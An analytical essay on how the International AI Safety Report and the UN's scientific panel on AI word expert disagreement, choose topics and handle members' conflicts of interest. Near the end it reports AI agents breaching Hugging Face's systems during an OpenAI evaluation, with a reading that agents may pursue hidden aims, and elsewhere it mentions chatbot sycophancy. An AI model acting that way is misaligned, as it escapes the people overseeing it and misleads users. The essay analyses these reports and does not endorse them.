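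Readers can see the chair's influence directly in one place, a note that Bengio added to the 2025 edition under his own title. The writers had finished the edition on 5 December 2024, and soon afterwards OpenAI announced strong test results for a new model, o3. Bengio wrote that the trends behind these results could have "profound implications" for AI risks. He also wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world, and admitted that he had not expected AI to pass one of the tests so soon. Footnotes in the key findings and the executive summary refer readers to the note. It made the edition more alarming, but sceptical readers could set it aside because he labelled it as the chair's.

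### What "some experts" conceals

The main text usually deals with disagreement by describing two or three camps. Its account of whether people will lose control of AI has changed with each edition.

In 2024, the International AI Safety Report described the likelihood of loss of control as "highly contentious" and noted that "a subset of researchers" thought the risk deserved consideration. In 2025, it described three camps on the risk over the next several years. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. In 2026, it described only two camps, one that considered loss of control implausible and one that thought it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention.

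The 2026 edition no longer lists the experts who considered a disaster likely as a separate group. They may still be included in the second camp, since anyone who thinks a disaster is likely also thinks it merits attention. But a government that read only this edition would not learn from the passage that some experts consider a disaster likely. The new sentence also drops the limit of several years, which makes the change more surprising, because the risk can only grow over a longer period.

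The change may simply reflect a narrower definition. The 2026 edition concentrates on especially severe scenarios, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, whereas the 2025 edition required only that there be no clear way to regain it. Fewer experts would call the severe version likely. Whatever the reason, the top of the range became less visible in the same period that the chair called for a ban on superintelligence. If his campaigning were driving the wording, one would expect the top of the range to have become more visible.

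A bigger problem is that "some" can mean almost any number. In the hypothetical field of 100 experts whose estimates average 5.1%, sixty put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and ten put it at 30%. If ten put it at 1% and sixty at 30%, the average would be 19.6%. The sentence "some experts consider it implausible, while others think it merits attention" would be true of both fields, but a government should probably respond to them quite differently.

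"Likely" is no clearer. The IPCC uses it for a probability of at least 66%. A reader who applied that scale to the 2025 edition would conclude that some experts put the probability of losing control within several years at 66% or more. That is much higher than most of the worried experts seem to believe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned camp began with a median of 25% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Some individuals give higher figures, but the passage attaches no percentage to "likely", "modest" or "implausible", so readers have to guess what probabilities these words mean.

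The International AI Safety Report has sometimes described disagreement more precisely. The interim edition called extreme forecasts of collapsing demand for human labour "relatively fringe" among economists, which at least tells the reader that few economists held this view. The 2026 edition gave probabilities for some forecasts of AI capabilities. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, so a reader can see how large the disagreement is and which group thought such progress more likely.

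The section on loss of control has no such numbers, although surveys had already produced many on related questions. The report could have included the 2022 tournament's separate medians for AI experts and superforecasters. Leaving them out is defensible because they concern extinction, which is a narrower outcome than loss of control, and because survey answers depend heavily on wording. But by writing "some experts", the report omits the uncertainty in the surveys as well as the numbers.

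The International AI Safety Report makes some claims without attributing them to a camp. It states without qualification that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, which is reassuring. Both full editions also state that managing the risk could require substantial preparation in advance, which is a reason for action. Most statements about the likelihood of the worst outcomes include the word "some". A hurried reader may therefore remember the reassurance about current systems as a finding and the warnings about future ones as opinion.

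### Too gloomy or too mild

The tone Seoighe complains about results from the report's purpose. Governments asked for a report on safety, so the contributors did not set out to assess the benefits of AI. The 2025 edition calls those benefits "vast" but leaves them outside its scope. An official who reads nothing else will see a long list of dangers and very little about benefits.

The 2025 edition seems to answer Seoighe's objection to the report's language, though the contributors do not present it as a reply. Its key findings warn that uncertainty can evoke fatalism, and end by stating that people's choices will determine the future of AI. Its introductory pages add that AI helps people and organisations most of the time. This seems a better reply than saying that the report never claimed to cover everything, which would defend its choice of subject but not its language.

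The interim edition also makes a value judgement that is in tension with the rule against policy recommendations. Its conclusion invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it, and infers an "urgent need" to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. The science alone does not establish that need, though many people would agree with it, because it also depends on how one weighs a missed danger against a false alarm. The 2026 edition is more even-handed and describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to harm.

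Someone who shares MIRI's view would make the opposite complaint. Many of the contributors are deeply worried, and some have said in public that AI could kill everyone. The report says only that some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, which a minister could read without becoming concerned. The 2007 sea-level range had a similar weakness, since readers remembered the number in the table and forgot the caveat about ice. The report gives no number for loss of control, and a reader may take that to mean the risk is low.

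The contributors' best reply, given in the interim edition, is that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. Hardly any research measures the probability of losing control of AI, so readers might trust a precise figure from a panel of famous people more than they should. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton for their work on neural networks, has called fears of an existential threat from AI "complete B.S." A range could represent the views of all three, which no single figure could do, and the 2026 edition already gives separate figures for different groups when it discusses the pace of progress.

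### Fewer topics in 2026

The report's choice of topics may matter more than its wording. The 2025 edition has 13 sections on particular risks, including bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research. The 2026 edition drops those six and adds one on human autonomy, which covers people's reliance on AI tools and companions, for a total of eight.

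Judging by the contents pages, the section on loss of control shrank from about ten pages to eight. The whole chapter on risks shrank more, from about 96 pages to 52, so loss of control went from roughly 10% of the chapter to 15%. The chapter's longest section in 2025, on the environment, is gone, and the longest is now the one on loss of control. A reader who judges importance by length would think the contributors had become more worried about loss of control, even though they wrote less about it and described it in milder terms.

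Bengio and colleagues explain the change openly. They say they now focus on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high. They also point out that the Bletchley summit's declaration singled out frontier risks. In a footnote, they list bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as subjects the new edition leaves out. Bengio writes that they made the change after extensive consultation.

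This is a reasonable case, and announcing the omissions is much better than letting readers discover them. The new scope includes fraud, unreliable software and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. But it moves attention towards the subjects that worry Bengio most, and the rules for the earlier editions gave the chair the final decision on scope. It also moves away from the only recorded dissenter's request for more on human rights and society.

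In his interview with Transformer, Bengio complained that people pay too little attention to how AI could create monopolies or help politicians entrench their power. The edition he was launching in that interview has no section on either problem, although the 2025 edition had one on the dominance of a few AI companies. This omission does not fit the theory that Bengio, as chair, simply chose his favourite subjects.

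The other reason for the narrower scope is that the UN's scientific panel would cover the broader effects of AI. This division works only if the panel covers the topics the safety report dropped. The panel published nothing substantive until five months after the 2026 edition, and critics then objected that it too had covered the harms of existing systems in less depth than catastrophic risks.

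## How the UN's scientific panel on AI treats disagreement and interests

The UN's scientific panel on AI now covers several subjects that the International AI Safety Report dropped in 2026, such as privacy and the environment. Bengio helps lead both projects, but they work under different rules. The UN General Assembly's August resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's size at 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts every year, excluding military uses, and do not prescribe policy. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

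More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Guterres promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight", Euronews (2026) reported. The United States objected. According to the Inquirer, its delegate said it would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* adds that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. The panel has one member from Russia, two from China and two from the United States. It had not yet met, so these objections were about who might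 influence it, not about anything it had written.

At their first meeting, in March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 and campaigns against disinformation. Bengio told reporters in July that he and Ressa were both very active in policy discussions outside the panel. Two advocates therefore lead the panel, but they are best known for different causes.

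### No government approval and little time

Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, compares the panel with older scientific bodies such as the IPCC. Oweke took part in the negotiations on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in administering the panel and choosing its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested pairing the experts with a council of 40 member states, but the resolution did not create one.

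| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Governments approve summaries line by line | None |
| Time for an assessment | Six to seven years | One year |
| Review of drafts | Outside experts and governments comment | Members read one another's drafts |
| Who writes the rules on conflicts | All member governments | The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs |
| Members' interests | A committee reviews confidential declarations | Members must declare interests, but the resolution does not require publication or recusal |

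Governments therefore cannot weaken the panel's findings as they might weaken an IPCC summary. Any pressure toward consensus has to come from the members themselves, or from their wish to be useful to governments.

Ressa said that the panel's members had only about a month and a half to write the July 2026 preliminary report. They divided into seven working groups, chose those that suited their expertise, and could attend any other group's meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions. In June, Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts and other interested parties.

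Members with so little time have to rely on other people's summaries of the evidence. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the International AI Safety Report's synthesis of AI's risks, so where the two agree, the panel is partly repeating the report.

### What "broad consensus" means

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In a disclaimer in its preliminary report, the panel calls the text "a broad consensus among its members" and says it does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

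Ressa, by contrast, described the agreement as a minimum. In June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she told the Assembly that "consensus has a cost" and that governments would receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the July press conference, also transcribed by UN Transcripts, she called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". But the disclaimer would be unnecessary if all 40 members agreed on everything. She also said that the members had built "toward the center", which is different from the minimum they all accept.

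The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct for the panel's caution. In the earlier example, 40 members whose typical estimate was 5% could agree unanimously only on "at least 0.5%". If only 32 had to agree, they could settle on about 2%. To recover the typical estimate, a reader would have to multiply the published figure by ten in the first case and by a little over two in the second.

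Ressa also applied the idea of a floor only to concern. The members had to agree about AI's benefits too, so the same process should have removed the most hopeful claims as well as the most alarming ones. A government that adjusts the risks upwards but not the benefits may end up with a gloomier picture than the members have.

The panel presents disagreement about the economy well. It includes both forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It reports that employment fell by about 15% in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, but that Danish data show almost no effect.

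The panel's treatment of loss of control is much less informative. The panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions. The lack of a guarantee is compatible with a probability of 1% or 60%. The International AI Safety Report mentions that some experts consider loss of control implausible, but the panel's passage on AI agents does not.

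Bengio described the disagreement more fully to reporters. He said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, a view he thought the evidence did not support, while others expect exponential progress to continue. Some people in AI companies think AI could be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years. He called himself agnostic.

Delegates from the European Union and Britain asked in June how the panel would handle disagreements. Ressa answered that any member can challenge wording or register that they cannot support it, "and that dissent stays visible". The preliminary report's contents page lists no section for dissenting views, although other members may be able to see them. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report did print Seoighe's objections.

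### Science and calls to act

Bengio defended the ban on policy recommendations by distinguishing truth from preferences. "When they mix, the truth gets distorted," he said, and gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. Governments discuss what to do in a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The co-chairs have not entirely separated the panel's scientific findings from calls to act. Ressa told the Assembly that the window to act was open and added, "That is what we are asking you to do." The preliminary report describes AI agents as a step change that "demands action". Neither statement endorses a particular law, but both call for action, and a scientist who considers false alarms worse than missed dangers could accept all the panel's evidence and still prefer to wait. The urgency is best read as a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and not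 as one of the panel's scientific findings.

### Complaints that point in different directions

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions can be expected to disagree, and that the panel should show this disagreement instead of smoothing it over. Smoothing over disagreement makes a text sound too certain, but does not by itself make it too alarming or too mild.

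Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's sources. The panel warns that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Yet its claims about AI's capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, and it does not explain how it corrects for this. For example, the flyingpenguin blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic pages and a post by a participant in Anthropic's own security project.

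A developer has reasons to make its models look impressive to customers and harmless to regulators. Relying on developers' claims could therefore lead the panel to overstate AI's capabilities and understate its dangers. The claims may be true, and outsiders can check some of those about Mythos because they concern flaws in publicly available software. The complaint is strongest for private safety tests that nobody else can repeat.

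It is harder to judge Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the panel gives catastrophic risk too much prominence and existing harms too little. Of the eight main sections on evidence, only the ones on measuring AI's capabilities and on AI agents are mainly about advanced systems. The others cover topics such as market concentration, unequal access and human rights. The executive summary also describes existing harms, such as AI-generated sexual abuse material, before possible catastrophes.

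The panel's publicity fits the complaint better. On the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's first thematic brief, in September, was on loss of control, although the European Union had suggested nine other subjects and the members had discussed a brief on children. But a serious incident had just occurred, which is a good reason to cover that subject first.

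Bengio is not the only prominent member whose interests are easy to find in the text. According to one of the eight sections, AI can erode "the shared reality", a phrase Ressa uses in her own warnings about disinformation. If the co-chairs did shape the priorities, they pushed in two directions, one towards the existing harms that Tucker and colleagues want the panel to stress. Bengio has explained that the panel as a whole chose the seven working groups' themes for their relevance to policy. That makes it less likely that one person set the agenda, but it does not explain how the members ranked the topics.

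Salvaggio argues that the panel's attempt at neutral wording hides the people responsible for AI. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users. Salvaggio replies that companies trained the chatbots in ways that strengthened this habit and then released them. He calls the result "the system from nowhere", an AI that seems to act without anyone having built it. He also thinks warnings about AI's terrifying power give the companies free advertising.

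This criticism is fair when applied to the definition of AI and the passages on deception, but Salvaggio goes too far in suggesting that the report effectively leaves out the people responsible. The panel reports that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and release internally. It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Two weeks before Salvaggio's article, Bengio told reporters that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under society's rules and incentives. His remarks make it less plausible that his concern with extinction led him to leave developers out of the definition.

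Naming the developer also leaves the technical question open, because a company can be fully responsible for an AI system that behaves in ways nobody there intended.

| Complaint | Direction it implies | The panel's position |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement removes contested findings | Risks too low, and perhaps benefits too | Ressa calls the result a floor |
| The text smooths over disagreement | Too certain, in either direction | Members can register dissent |
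| The evidence comes from developers | Capabilities too high, dangers too low | It warns about developers' tests but states no correction |
| Priorities match members' interests | Too much on catastrophe, too little on existing harms | Members chose the themes together |
| Wording hides developers | AI too independent, companies too blameless | Bengio says that people choose how AI develops |

These complaints cannot be combined into a single finding that the panel is biased. Following Tucker and colleagues' advice on priorities might make its next report less alarming about the future, but publishing its members' highest private estimates would make the report more alarming.

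### What the September brief predicts

During an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026, AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published an advance unedited brief about the incident on 21 September, while world leaders were gathering in New York. Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) explains that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat this uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. This is a sensible way to write about a single event, because one breach shows that such a thing can happen but not how often. Estimating the frequency would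 also require knowing how many similar evaluations ended without a breach.

The panel also gives two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The second, which worries the panel more, is that the way companies now train agents can give them aims of their own, which they may pursue while hiding what they do. Better security would help with the first problem but might not be enough for the second.

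Bengio emphasizes the second reading in the press release. He says researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if its goal is misaligned, it is able to pursue that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. In this incident, he says, "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory." He concludes that the incident raises serious questions about how companies train AI agents.

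His comment is compatible with the panel's refusal to predict in the brief, because conditions that could lead to an outcome do not make it certain, and people did halt this incident. But a reader who sees only the quotation, or the headline based on it, might think the panel considers a severe loss of control likely.

The unsigned text of the press release is more dramatic than its quotation from Bengio, the panel's co-chair. It includes the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is broader than anything in his quotation. In February, Bengio's public positions had mostly been more urgent than the text of the International AI Safety Report, but by September the panel's publicity was at least as urgent as he was. The press release does not show whether the members had become more worried or someone had just written a more striking summary.

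### What a funding tie can show

Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Official documents show that some members have interests in the field, but not that any member broke a rule. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report names its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. Readers therefore cannot tell which ties members had disclosed to the UN.

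Some members also work for technology companies. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, and Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The panel's threshold for consensus, which it has not explained, also determines how much its members' interests matter. Any one of the four could block a sentence if the panel required unanimity, but they would need five allies if 32 votes were enough.

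A financial tie gives someone a possible motive to distort a finding, but it is not evidence that they did. Medical researchers showed an effect of sponsorship by comparing many sponsored and unsponsored studies. To show distortion in a single report, a critic would have to show that a specific finding departs from the evidence in the direction that suits the funder.

The last step is especially difficult with AI. An investor in OpenAI might want the panel to call AI safe, so that governments don't regulate it, or extremely powerful, which could raise the value of the shares. If strict rules would burden smaller competitors more than OpenAI, the investor might even want the panel to call AI dangerous. A critic who chooses among these motives after reading the text can attribute any finding to the investor's financial tie.

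The September brief is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. A panel that wanted to protect OpenAI is unlikely to have published a brief on a breach by OpenAI's agents and questioned how companies train their agents. Someone who agrees with Salvaggio could reply that even this publicity makes the product seem powerful. If so, neither praise nor criticism of OpenAI would count as evidence of independence, and no one could test the accusation by reading the panel's work.

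The same caution applies to the critics. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published both their article and Salvaggio's, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Their article discloses both facts, and neither makes its arguments wrong.

### Disclosure, recusal, dissent and separate funding

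The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, as candidates and throughout their terms. When the European Union asked in June how the panel manages conflicts in practice, Ressa pointed to the members' diversity, their service in a personal capacity, collective drafting and continued engagement with every region. These may all help, but none is a rule for what a member with a conflict should do.

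Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing itemised declarations for every member. The European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. Publication would have allowed readers to check Byline Times' claims against the members' own statements. It would also let readers allow for a motive that would otherwise be hidden, as in the economic models of advocacy, at least where they can tell in which direction it would bias the member. The declarations should include leading roles in campaigns, because the resolution's categories do not explicitly mention advocacy and members may not think of it as an interest.

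Disclosing interests does not change the text, so Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee and rules on when a member must step aside from a decision (recusal). Oweke reports that the co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write and administer the panel's procedures, so they control rules that apply to themselves. A separate committee would be a clear improvement.

Recusal works best when it is narrow. An employee of Google DeepMind could explain how the company tests its models but let others decide how the panel describes the results. Bengio could do the same for research that LawZero is pursuing. Excluding everyone with a strong opinion about catastrophe would remove much of the panel's knowledge and bias its membership in the opposite direction.

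Publishing dissents would address the smoothing more directly, and the panel could start with the objections that Ressa says members can already register. Signed dissents would probably be rare, since few people want to criticise colleagues in public. The panel could also publish how many members accept each major finding, without naming them. On technical questions, it should give separate figures for the relevant working group, because a specialist in farming or child safety may know little about AI agents. Better still, members could submit estimates privately before drafting begins, which would show whether the "floor" is lower than what they believe.

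Pooled funding would do least about the members' own interests. Tucker and colleagues propose that governments pay into a common pool, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular report, and that a firewall separate the panel from its secretariat, which the UN's digital policy office coordinates. The UN says in its FAQ about the panel that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. A common pool would still make it harder for a donor to reward or punish the panel, which matters because the resolution encourages voluntary contributions and Bengio asked governments at his June briefing to fund more meetings. But it would not change who employs the members, who funds their research or which causes they support.
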